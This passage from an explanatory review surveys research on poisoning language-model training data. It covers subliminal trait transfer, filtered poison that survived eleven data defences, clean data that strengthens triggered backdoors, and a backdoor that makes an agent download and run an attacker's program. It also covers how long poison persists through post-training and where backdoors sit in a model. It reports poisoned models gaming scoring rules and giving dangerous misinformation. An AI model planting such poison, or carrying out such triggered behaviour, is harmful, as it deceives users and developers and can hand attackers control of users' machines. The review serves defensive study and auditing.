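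Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about unrelated subjects. They kept only the paraphrases that another model rated as almost perfectly faithful. Student models trained on these paraphrases named dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher model, and eagles 11.1 points more often. For the other three animals, the effects were small or not statistically significant. The preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins.

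Some developers clean web pages by having a language model rewrite them. This removes odd strings, but it also makes the rewriting model a teacher, and any hidden trait it has might pass to the model trained on the rewritten pages. Gisler and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student, so their evidence is most relevant to developers who rewrite text with the model they will then train.

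### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried to make this kind of poison work on ordinary fine-tuning data and across different models. Their teacher model, Gemma-3 or GPT-4.1, answered everyday requests under instructions to be brief and to feel warmly about a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then discarded every answer that matched any of about a hundred search patterns for the target, or in which a judge model detected any favourable sentiment. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. In one sample from the pro-UK data, the answer to a temperature conversion question is "59°".

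The four main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. After training, the researchers asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or similar, and counted how often it named the target. The attack worked in nearly all combinations, while students trained on clean concise answers almost never named the targets. It also worked on newer or unrelated models, but unevenly. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%. The attack therefore doesn't require a shared starting point. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar human text learn similar associations between wording and subjects, but they have not found the features that carry the effect.

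They report that the attack survived 11 defences applied to the data. One of the 11 only removes a random tenth of the samples and serves as a control. The "informed" versions knew the target and how the attack worked, or had clean data made in the same way for comparison. These are the results for GPT-4.1 mini trained on Gemma-3's answers:

| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
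|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Model as judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Model as judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four searches for clusters or outliers (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
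| Classifier trained on real samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The four searches (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest) convert each sample into a vector with a separate model and look for outliers, but none made much difference. The word-frequency filter and the judge each caught every sample of a conventional backdoor that used a conspicuous string, but they flagged at most 5.8% of the Phantom Transfer samples. Their basic versions wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean samples, so they did little better than chance.

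The experiment's design partly explains why the judge failed. The same model had already screened every sample while the researchers were making the dataset, so a second screening was likely to find little. The result is still realistic, because an attacker can also run samples through a filter that defenders are likely to use and publish only those that pass.

Paraphrasing weakened the attack more than the researchers' phrase "marginal reductions" suggests. In this student model, it cut the success rate by half or more for three of the four targets, though the rate for the fourth, the UK, rose by eight answers out of 50. The attack still worked after paraphrasing, with success rates of 22% to 52%, far above those of clean models.

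Most of the effect remained after the informed judge removed anything that seemed related to the target. This step was meant to answer the objection that the filters had missed some overt samples. Gisler and colleagues raised that objection to an early version of the work, where associations with the target remained in the text and could be used to detect the poison. Draganov and colleagues also made unfiltered datasets by adding a direction for the target sentiment to the teacher's hidden states. The text was openly favourable to the target, yet it usually had a weaker effect than the filtered datasets, a result they call confusing.

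A capable reader can sometimes recognise the poison by examining many samples at once. A reader tried this with Claude, and Dur replied by describing a test on three datasets that Claude had identified in the reader's experiment. In Dur's test, Claude was told only that the data might be poisoned, and nothing about subliminal learning. It got one of the three right. It recognised the pro-Stalin data as favourable to Russia, but thought the pro-UK data was meant to make a model worse at design tasks. This small, informal test suggests that recognising the poison depends heavily on knowing what to look for.

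The researchers also built a backdoored version, in which half the samples were clean and a mention of Reagan made the student favour Catholicism. This backdoor survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, but the reverse, with Catholicism as the trigger and Reagan as the target, worked much less well. Asking the trained models direct questions detected the simple pro-Reagan attack in every evaluation, though it also gave false alarms on a clean model 30% of the time. It did much worse at detecting the backdoor.

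### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Phantom Transfer got weaker as the share of clean data grew. Two thousand poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the proportion of poisoned samples mattered more than their number. This is expected when a trait is always active, because every clean example of the same task teaches the model to behave normally. The opposite can happen when the trait depends on a trigger.

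In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some poisoned data had almost no effect until they mixed it with clean examples. In the experiment closest to real safety problems, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated scoring rule on low-stakes tasks. Each example included an inoculation prompt, a system prompt that openly asks for such behaviour. Developers use these prompts in the hope that the model will misbehave only when asked. The clean examples were the untrained model's own answers to other tasks from the same collection, under an ordinary assistant prompt.

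Every training set had 970 examples. When all of them were poisoned, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 (20%) were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7%. The model trained on this mixture once told a worried relative that a swallowed button battery was safe. Under the ordinary prompt the rate stayed at 4.5%, so a test that used only that prompt would have found nothing in either model.

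The other experiments held the poison fixed and added clean examples:

| Poison | Effect measured when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With similar clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists from a teacher told to use German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% (100,000 added) |
| 600 obsolete names of birds | Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% (20,000 added) |
| 500 mislabelled images of digits | Other digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% (9,000 added) |

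The first two rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the third is for a small image classifier. The effects were rare or absent without the trigger. The bird figures are probably too high, because a model scored the answers. When a person checked a sample of positive answers from a second model, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona.

Longer training doesn't explain the German result. Students trained on the same 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as those given the largest mixture never answered in German, and even students trained on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data did so at most 4.0% of the time. The clean data also had to resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the rate was 0%. In the misalignment experiment, a common set of general instructions had a weaker effect than the matched examples, at 9.7%.

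Clarke and colleagues explain the pattern with a regression, a formula that predicts the trait from two features: whether an example contains the training task (such as continuing a list) and whether it contains the trigger. The model has to decide how much of the trait to credit to each. Let *b*_task and *b*_trigger be the two amounts, with 1 standing for the full trait. For clean examples that match the poison exactly, training minimises

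*n*_p(1 − *b*_task − *b*_trigger)² + *n*_c *b*_task² + *a b*_task² + *c b*_trigger²,

where *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The last two terms are penalties that keep the model close to its original state. The task fills most of each example and the trigger may be a single name, so the researchers assume that crediting the task takes a much smaller change to the model, and make *a* much smaller than *c*. The best value for the trigger is then

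*b*_trigger = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *n*_c)).

With their illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula predicts how strongly the trait will appear in four kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Task? | Trigger? | Trained on poison alone | With 100,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training example | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Clean training example | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.01 |
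| Chat with the trigger | No | Yes | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary chat | No | No | 0 | 0 |

In the poison alone, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could explain the trait. The penalty makes the model link the trait to the task. Chats don't contain the task, so a tester who chats with this model sees almost no sign of the trait. Adding the clean examples, which contain the task without the trait, makes the model link the trait to the trigger instead. The trait then appears in any chat that contains the trigger.

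The hidden states of the German students fit this account. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the poison shifted them slightly towards German whether or not the trigger name was present, even though the student didn't answer in German. In a student trained on 5,000 of those lists plus clean ones, the shift was six times as large as in the first student when the name was present, and close to zero when it wasn't.

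A second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data at all, which the regression formula predicts should not happen. More dilution also doesn't always strengthen the effect. With only 500 poisoned lists, the effect nearly vanished once the batches of examples that the model processed together contained, on average, well under one poisoned list.

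### Auditing a dataset in parts

Suppose a developer buys similar task examples from two suppliers, and one supplier's examples are poisoned and all carry the same header. The developer fine-tunes a test model on each set, finds nothing wrong with either, and combines them. A model trained on the combined set could then learn a backdoor triggered by the header. Clarke and colleagues describe a version with no adversary, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of those has an unwanted trait, its subject area could become the trigger for that trait in the new model.

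Removing one dataset at a time and retraining would show that something was wrong, but it could point to the wrong supplier, because removing the poisoned set would remove the backdoor and removing the clean set that made it learnable might too. The safer test is to train on the final mixture and then test the model with each source's distinctive features present, such as its headers, templates and system prompts. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising these features before mixing. They have not tested this as a defence, but when they removed the names from every example in the German experiment, the rate fell to 0% in all nine versions.

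Other methods examine a whole dataset or its effect on a model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search for a written instruction that captures a dataset's hidden trait. The search worked on data that affects models other than the one used to select the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies the trait from the change in the student's weights, without using the data. Gisler and colleagues recommend recording which model produced each piece of text and testing that model directly. Testing the model is often easier than searching its output, if the developer knows where the text came from.

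These experiments show that inspecting single examples is not enough, but they don't show how common such poison is or whether it would work on the web. The researchers constructed all the datasets, and the student models were small, except for some of OpenAI's. They didn't try any of the attacks in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues used LoRA for nearly all their language models. When they trained all the weights instead, all nine students learned to answer in German, but six later stopped doing so, which supports the view that these effects are fragile.

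The doses were also high. Phantom Transfer's main datasets were entirely poison, and the misalignment result required a dataset that was one-fifth poison. The lowest dose that produced German answers in Qwen3-8B was about 500 lists among 100,000. By comparison, the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on roughly one poisoned document per billion tokens, so nearly all its training batches would have contained none. Ordinary filters for web text would also reject lists of numbers. The danger is therefore best established for fine-tuning data, especially data written by other models, where developers apply different filters and a single source can supply a large share of the examples.

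## How much surviving poison changes a model, and whether the change lasts

Poison that survives cleaning is a tiny part of a model's training data and may be too little to change the model. Whether it does could depend on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. In a dataset of fixed size, the share increases with the number, so only experiments on datasets of different sizes can show which one matters.

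Souly and colleagues ran such an experiment with their gibberish backdoor. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing power well. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They ran each setup three times at each of three doses of poison, which produced 72 models. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, raising perplexity by more than 200, when a rise of 50 already means visibly broken text. The models also learned the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text by then.

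### Why a count and a share lead to different advice

The table shows what share of the training data those 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens, make up. It includes a hypothetical dataset of 10 trillion tokens for comparison. The last column shows how many documents an attacker would need if the share had to stay at 0.0035%.

| Training data | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
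|---|---|---|
| 6 billion tokens (600M model, half-length run) | 0.007% | 125 |
| 12 billion tokens (600M model) | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13B model) | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |
| 10 trillion tokens (imaginary) | 0.000004% | about 210,000 |

These results indicate that the number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the dataset, decides the outcome. If so, adding clean data does little to protect a model, even for developers with the largest datasets. They have to limit the number of documents that an outsider could have written. Random spot checks also become less useful as the dataset grows. In the 13B model's data, a reviewer would have to read about a billion tokens, on average, to find one poisoned document.

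The 
difference between the share and the number of poisoned documents also affects how to judge a cleaning step. Discarding a random half of a dataset halves the number but leaves the share unchanged. Repeating selected documents, as FineWeb2 does, increases the number of times the model trains on any poison among them. However, the poisoned documents in this study were all different, so repeated copies of one document might have less effect than the same number of different documents.

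Because the models and datasets mostly grew together, two effects could be cancelling out: larger models may learn from fewer examples, while extra clean data weakens the poison. The half-length and double-length runs suggest that any weakening is small, since they changed the amount of data without changing the model. The fine-tuning experiments agree. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to answer in German after a trigger. At all three sizes, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass an 80% success rate. They fitted a formula to the results,

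success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9ᵏ),

where *n* is the number of examples and *k* the number that are poisoned. Solving for *k* gives

*k* = [ln ln(*n*/2) − ln ln(1/success rate)] / ln(1/0.9).

Dataset size appears in the formula only inside a double logarithm, so increasing it from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five to the number of poisoned examples needed, whatever the target success rate. The formula puts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the number needed in the runs, so it is only a guide to the shape of the relationship.

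The effect of poisoned examples also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and on how the poison is spread across batches. With 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In a separate pretraining experiment, poison packed into a few batches had less effect per document than poison spread over many. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

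### A backdoor that 250 documents did not plant

Models easily learn to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues tried to plant a harder behaviour in models that they then trained as agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. A trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They tested two kinds of trigger, a rare string that an attacker would have to get into the agent's input and ordinary text that can occur naturally in a user's request.

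They tried 250 documents in five runs, covering the two triggers and models from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the backdoor never worked. Their documents were about 200 tokens each, much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens. But length doesn't explain the whole difference, because even with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each.

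These are the results for the rare string after all post-training, with one run per row:

| Model | Poisoned documents | Poison rate (tokens) | Prompts with a success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 0.6B | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7B | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4B | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4B | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4B | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |

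These results don't rise consistently with either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the dataset, probably in part because of chance. Three runs of the 4B model at the highest dose ended between 3.8% and 20.0%. Three runs of the 1.7B model averaged only 4.0%, though they used ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger dataset.

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple backdoor, measured straight after pretraining. More complex behaviours can need far more documents, and no experiment has ruled out that some behaviours need fewer.

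### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues studied how further clean training affects their other backdoor, which switches a model from English to German. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and trained it on poisoned data until the backdoor worked almost every time. They then trained it on clean pretraining data for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. The backdoor's success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

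In a related run, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same amount. Relying on clean data to remove a backdoor would therefore become less and less efficient. The model had also begun to switch languages after phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected this quickly but left much of the backdoor in place, so a defender would have become less likely to discover the backdoor by accident.

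Training aimed at the behaviour worked much better. Fine-tuning the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers reduced the success rate almost to zero. For a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought it below 30%. However, a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not know which behaviour to train against, as the researchers did.

Zhang and colleagues tested a more ordinary kind of post-training. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% (100 million) were poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, chosen to make them helpful and safe, and applied DPO. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect:

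- Models with the gibberish backdoor produced gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts, and behaved like clean models without the trigger.
- Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which may contain private information. The larger poisoned models revealed more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
- Planted preferences and false facts, which needed no trigger, made the models more likely to favour the attacker's answer on new questions.

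Only the jailbreak attack failed. The models could not answer harmful requests coherently even before safety training, so post-training had little to remove.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack with less poison. It clearly lasted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%, or about 100,000. Souly and colleagues found a similar threshold before post-training: 420,000 poisoned tokens worked and 168,000 did not. The models and tests differ, but the similar thresholds suggest that ordinary post-training does little against this backdoor. Zhang and colleagues could not have separated the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from that of their share of the training data, because all their models trained on the same amount of text.

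### A planted preference that fades

Graf and colleagues poisoned training data with short questions and answers that favoured one company over its competitor, the sort of text an attacker could post in a web comment. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 such texts, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. They trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations and safety examples (instruction tuning). They tested whether each model assigned a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

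With 0.1% of tokens poisoned, the pretrained 1.3B model favoured the attacker's company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model of the same size. The shift was 18.6 points for the 65M model. After instruction tuning, 2.6 points remained in the larger model and 7.4 in the smaller one.

The larger models also read more text, so the same poison rate gave them more poison: about 52 million tokens for the 1.3B model against 2.6 million for the 65M model. Arranging some of the results by the number of poisoned tokens makes the comparison fairer:

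| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Model and poison rate | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning | Share of shift kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000 | 65M, 0.01% | 9.5 points | 5.5 points | 58% |
| 280,000 | 709M, 0.001% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 2.6 million | 65M, 0.1% | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 2.8 million | 709M, 0.01% | 17.6 | 2.7 | 15% |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B, 0.01% | 18.7 | 3.3 | 18% |
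| 6 million | 150M, 0.1% | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 52 million | 1.3B, 0.1% | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

After pretraining, the shift follows the number of poisoned tokens quite closely. The 65M and 709M models shifted by similar amounts when trained on similar amounts of poison, although the poison rates differed tenfold. This is further evidence for measuring poison by token count rather than rate, here with poison that had no trigger. The match isn't perfect, since about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted the 150M model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted the 1.3B model by 11.2. Beyond a few million tokens, more poison made little difference.

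After instruction tuning, the 709M model kept much less of the shift than the 65M model, even where both had started with about the same dose and shift. So a difference in dose doesn't explain why the larger models lost more. But the smallest shifts are uncertain because the test had only 20 held-out texts for each pair of companies.

The 520,000 tokens that shifted the 1.3B model by 11.2 points would fill about 10,000 comments of about 50 tokens each. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need about 8 million attempts to get that many comments into the data. Only 2.3 points of the shift survived instruction tuning.

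### A planted command that grows with the model

Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their backdoor. Each model read 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, before its clean post-training. These are the final results when the trigger was ordinary text:

| Model | Success in any of 32 attempts | Range over three runs | Success in a single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
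| 1.7B | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

A single attempt worked about half the time in the 4B model, which is still alarming because the command could give an attacker control of the user's machine. The average rises with model size on both measures, although results vary widely between runs of the two smaller models.

For the rare string, the backdoor in the 4B model succeeded on an average of 10.5% of prompts with 32 attempts per prompt and 1.8% with one. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance per attempt, 32 attempts would succeed on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure is much lower because the backdoor worked on a minority of prompts, where roughly one attempt in six succeeded, and almost never on the rest. Varying the prompts as well as repeating them therefore gives a tester a better chance of finding the backdoor.

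Chance also affects when the backdoor becomes visible. It was usually weak before fine-tuning, but one of the three 4B models already showed it on 85.0% of prompts after pretraining, compared with 1.3% for the model that showed it least.

### Why the studies disagree about size

Larger models lost more of a planted preference in one study but kept more of a planted command in the other. This may be because the command had a trigger. Clean post-training data doesn't contain the trigger, so it doesn't directly train the model to respond differently when the trigger appears. Ordinary conversations in that data may involve a general preference, however, so training on them can change it.

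But a trigger doesn't guarantee that poison lasts, and poison can last without one. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a triggered backdoor with a few thousand examples. Zhang and colleagues planted preferences that had no trigger, and these lasted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear pattern by size. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoning with chat transcripts that showed the agent obeying the trigger. At 4 billion parameters, with the same ordinary-text trigger, the transcripts reached only 3.2% after post-training, while documents that stated the rule in prose reached 92.7%.

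Overlap between the poison and the post-training data explains more of this. The English answers to German questions contradicted the language-switching backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a response pattern learned from transcripts but don't correct a "fact" stated in prose. Nearly half of their fine-tuning examples were command-line tasks, yet the backdoor survived, so clean data may have to contradict the planted behaviour as well as cover the same subject.

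Graf and colleagues' comparison of formats fits this account less well. If resembling chats made poison easier to overwrite, their poison labelled as a conversation should have faded faster than the same kind of text without labels. In the 1.3B model, the labelled poison faded more slowly, with 2.6 points left compared with −0.3 for the unlabelled poison. In the 65M model, it faded faster, with 7.4 points left compared with 9.0.

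Overlap alone also doesn't explain why model size had opposite effects in the two studies. Larger models might adapt more completely to what post-training covers and change less in what it doesn't cover. This would fit both results, but neither study tested it. Hu and colleagues' smaller models had also been trained on far more text per parameter than their larger ones, whereas Graf and colleagues kept that ratio constant.

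The test methods exaggerate the contrast. Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the format of its own poison and each tuned model in a chat format, so some of the apparent loss may come from the change of format. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the pretrained models were unfamiliar with the chat format, which made the backdoor seem to grow during fine-tuning. Allowing 32 attempts also raises success rates, but it can't explain the trend with size, because the single-attempt rates rise too.

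Researchers could settle the question by planting both kinds of poison in the same models and testing those models in the same formats before and after the same post-training. Until someone does this, developers can't assume that a larger model will lose the effects of poison, and they need to measure triggered and untriggered effects separately.

### One stray token per example

In fine-tuning for classification, a very small change to each example can largely determine a model's predictions if many examples contain it. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Sekhsaria, Mateos Salles and colleagues (2025) inserted a date at a random place in film reviews with one label, either positive or negative, and used LoRA to train models to predict the label. They then put the date into all 25,000 test reviews. A model trained to connect the date with one label gave that label to 24,686 reviews, and a model trained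 with the opposite connection gave the other label to 24,488. The comparison model split the reviews 14,003 to 10,997.

Faulty cleaning can also create a shortcut without an attacker. It can leave HTML tags, template text or dates in the examples from one source, and if most of those examples have the same label, the model can learn to predict the label from these leftovers. Someone who later notices the shortcut can control the model's answers by adding the same token to an input.

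The effect of LoRA's rank, which sets how many weights LoRA adds, depended on how many tokens the researchers inserted. With one inserted token per example, a higher rank made the models rely on that token more. When the inserted tokens made up 10% of each affected text, a higher rank helped the models use the rest of the text. Mateos Salles reports the same reversal in a Brown University thesis.

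This poisoning rate is much higher than in the pretraining studies. The token appears in 50% of training examples according to the paper's text and 100% according to its table. At either rate, the token would predict the label very well, and the training objective directly rewards a classifier for using it. The result therefore doesn't show that one token per document would affect a model in pretraining, or that the shortcut would survive further training on clean examples.

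Developers can look for this problem before training by counting how often each token, or each type of token such as dates and tags, occurs under each label. *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a related paper on the same models and datasets, proposes paraphrasing the fine-tuning text to remove malicious tokens. Developers can also test the finished classifier by inserting the suspected token into ordinary examples of every class and checking whether the predictions change.

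## Finding where in the model the change sits

How common a trigger's tokens are partly determines whether poison changes a model's embedding table or its later layers, because training moves a rare token's row in that table very differently from a common token's.

### How training moves a row

Each training step computes the loss *L*, the model's prediction error on a batch of text, and its gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. The optimiser then moves each weight a small step in the direction that should reduce the loss.

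Let *x*ᵢ be the vector that enters the first layer at position *i*, and *t*ᵢ the token at that position. A small change to row *k* of the embedding table *E* changes *x*ᵢ by the same amount wherever *t*ᵢ = *k*, and has no effect on the vectors at other positions. The gradient for the row is therefore the sum of the gradients at the positions where its token occurs:

∂*L*/∂*E*[*k*] = Σ ∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ, over all positions *i* with *t*ᵢ = *k*.

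If the token doesn't occur in a batch, the sum is empty and the batch contributes nothing to the row's update. The model therefore learns a token's row only from texts that contain the token.

Suppose 250 poisoned documents each contain a token once. If the token occurs 50 times in the rest of the data, the poison supplies 250 of the 300 terms that move the token's row during training, or 83%. If it occurs a million times elsewhere, the share is 0.025%. These shares are only a rough guide because the terms differ in size. Adam, a widely used optimiser, scales each weight's steps by the size of its recent gradients, so a rarely used row can move in large steps when its token appears.

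Rare tokens can have unusual embedding rows without any poison. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports that when a language model began training from scratch on Wikipedia text, the rows for the rarest group of tokens were the first to separate from the rest. An odd-looking row is therefore weak evidence of poison unless the same row looks normal in a matched clean control.

### When the input and output share a table

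A language model also needs a table at its other end. To predict the next token, it multiplies the final hidden state *h*ᵢ by an output vector *U*[*k*] for every token *k* in the vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities *p*ᵢ(*k*). The gradient for an output row is

∂*L*/∂*U*[*k*] = Σ (*p*ᵢ(*k*) − *y*ᵢ(*k*)) *h*ᵢ, over all positions *i*,

where *y*ᵢ(*k*) is 1 if *k* is the token that actually comes next and 0 otherwise. The probability is never exactly zero, so every position moves every row at least slightly.

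Some models save memory by using one table for both input and output embeddings, which is called weight tying. *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016) explains that each row then receives the sum of the input and output gradients. A row can therefore change even when its token is absent. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that about 70% of the gradient signal came from the output side during the first 1,000 steps of training OLMo-1B with a shared table.

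In a model with separate input and output embedding tables, a large change in a rare token's input row suggests that the few texts containing the token caused it. In a tied model, which uses one table for both, ordinary text also changes the row. Poison also changes the rows of tokens that the attacker wants the model to write, so a changed row may belong to the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger.

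### Which triggers a row can store

If a trigger is a single rare token, training can store much of the backdoor in that token's row of the embedding matrix. The row can move until the model's layers respond to it as the attacker wants, and training on clean text that never contains the token does little to move it back.

A model has to recognise a trigger made of common tokens mostly in its layers, not in its embedding table. Suppose the trigger is "river" followed by "bank". Because "bank" has only one embedding row, changing that row to mark the pair would also affect "bank" everywhere else. Training on ordinary sentences containing "bank" would also keep moving the row back towards its usual value. The model first combines information about the two words in an attention step. The same is true of an unusual string that the tokeniser splits into common tokens.

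Training may not store in an embedding row everything the row could hold. Poisoned texts also produce gradients for the layers, so the model's response to even a rare trigger may be stored there. LoRA fine-tuning usually adds weights only to the layers, in which case the embedding table can't change.

In older systems, there was rarely any question of where the change sat, because the table of word vectors was the whole product and other software was built on top of it. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) describes how planted text could change which words were close together in such a table. Filtering aggressive enough to remove most of the genuine text didn't stop the attack. Today's language models train their tables together with many layers, so that result doesn't show where in the model the same poisoned text would cause a change.

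### Swapping tables between two models

A direct way to locate a backdoor is to exchange parts between a backdoored model and its clean counterpart. The tester builds one model from the clean table and the backdoored layers, and another from the backdoored table and the clean layers. Then the tester runs triggered text through both:

| Clean table, backdoored layers | Backdoored table, clean layers | Where the backdoor sits |
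|---|---|---|
| Backdoor works | Backdoor fails | In the layers |
| Backdoor fails | Backdoor works | In the table |
| Backdoor fails | Backdoor fails | In both, each depending on the other |
| Backdoor works | Backdoor works | In both, each sufficient alone |

The two models must share their starting weights. Otherwise their layers may be fitted to quite different vectors, and the combined models could fail for reasons unrelated to poison. The tester should check that both combinations still handle clean text normally. If the model ties its input and output embedding tables, the tester should swap only the copy used for input, because replacing the output table as well would mix the effects of two changes.

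Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, ran this test on BERT. They had trained the model so that any of nine triggers would produce a fixed output vector, which a classifier added later would then read. They fed 200 clean and 200 triggered texts to each version and compared the outputs by cosine similarity. On triggered text the result was about as clear as it could be:

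| Combined model | Similarity to the backdoored model's output | Similarity to the clean model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean table, backdoored layers | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Backdoored table, clean layers | −0.02 | 0.97 |

On clean text all the similarities were at least 0.97, so the swap itself had done little damage. The backdoor was in the layers.

The researchers also looked at attention scores, which show how strongly each position draws on the others. One trigger was a short string that BERT's tokeniser splits into two pieces. In the backdoored model's first three layers, the first piece drew on the second. In the last six layers, the position that supplies the classifier's input drew heavily on the first piece. Inserting the first piece alone never activated the backdoor, however many copies they used. These results are what one would expect if the layers have to recognise a combination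 of ordinary tokens, although attention scores alone don't prove what caused the output.

Very common words also worked as triggers. In one test the trigger was "the", and the backdoor survived clean fine-tuning on 8,000 examples that contained the word 40,124 times. The model still behaved normally on most sentences because it reacted only to texts with enough copies of the word. The embedding row for "the" is the same at every occurrence, so the count must have come from the layers.

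Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022), in *Apple of Sodom*, reached the same conclusion with BadCSE, an attack that tampers with the vectors BERT produces for whole sentences. They swapped the tables in the same way and plotted the output vectors in two dimensions. For clean sentences, the four models' points largely overlapped. For triggered sentences, the points formed two groups, one for each set of layers, regardless of which table the model used. This is weaker evidence than the similarity scores because a two-dimensional plot distorts distances.

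Both experiments used BERT, a small model by current standards, and their attackers controlled the training procedure and could push the output vectors directly towards a target. An adversary who only posts text on the web can do neither, so the results don't establish where poisoned web text would change a current model.

### When one row is enough

An earlier attack on BERT put the whole backdoor in the embedding table. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) replaced only the row for one rare word, which changed 768 numbers, or about 0.0007% of the model.

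The edited row was enough to control sentiment classifiers. On short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 92.55%. On longer reviews from IMDb, the attack succeeded 99.24% of the time, and clean accuracy went from 93.58% to 93.57%. Clean accuracy barely changes because the model doesn't look up the edited row when a text lacks the trigger word. The attack worked nearly as well when the researchers had no reviews and optimised the row on Wikipedia text.

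The edit also survived clean fine-tuning, with success rates of 98% to 100%. The gradient formula partly explains this, because fine-tuning texts that don't contain the trigger word don't update its row. For comparison, the researchers poisoned SST-2 reviews, trained all the weights on them and then fine-tuned the model on clean IMDb reviews. That backdoor's success rate fell to 34.6%, compared with 98.3% for the edited row. They attribute the low rate partly to the difference in length between SST-2 and IMDb reviews, so where the backdoor was stored doesn't explain the whole gap.

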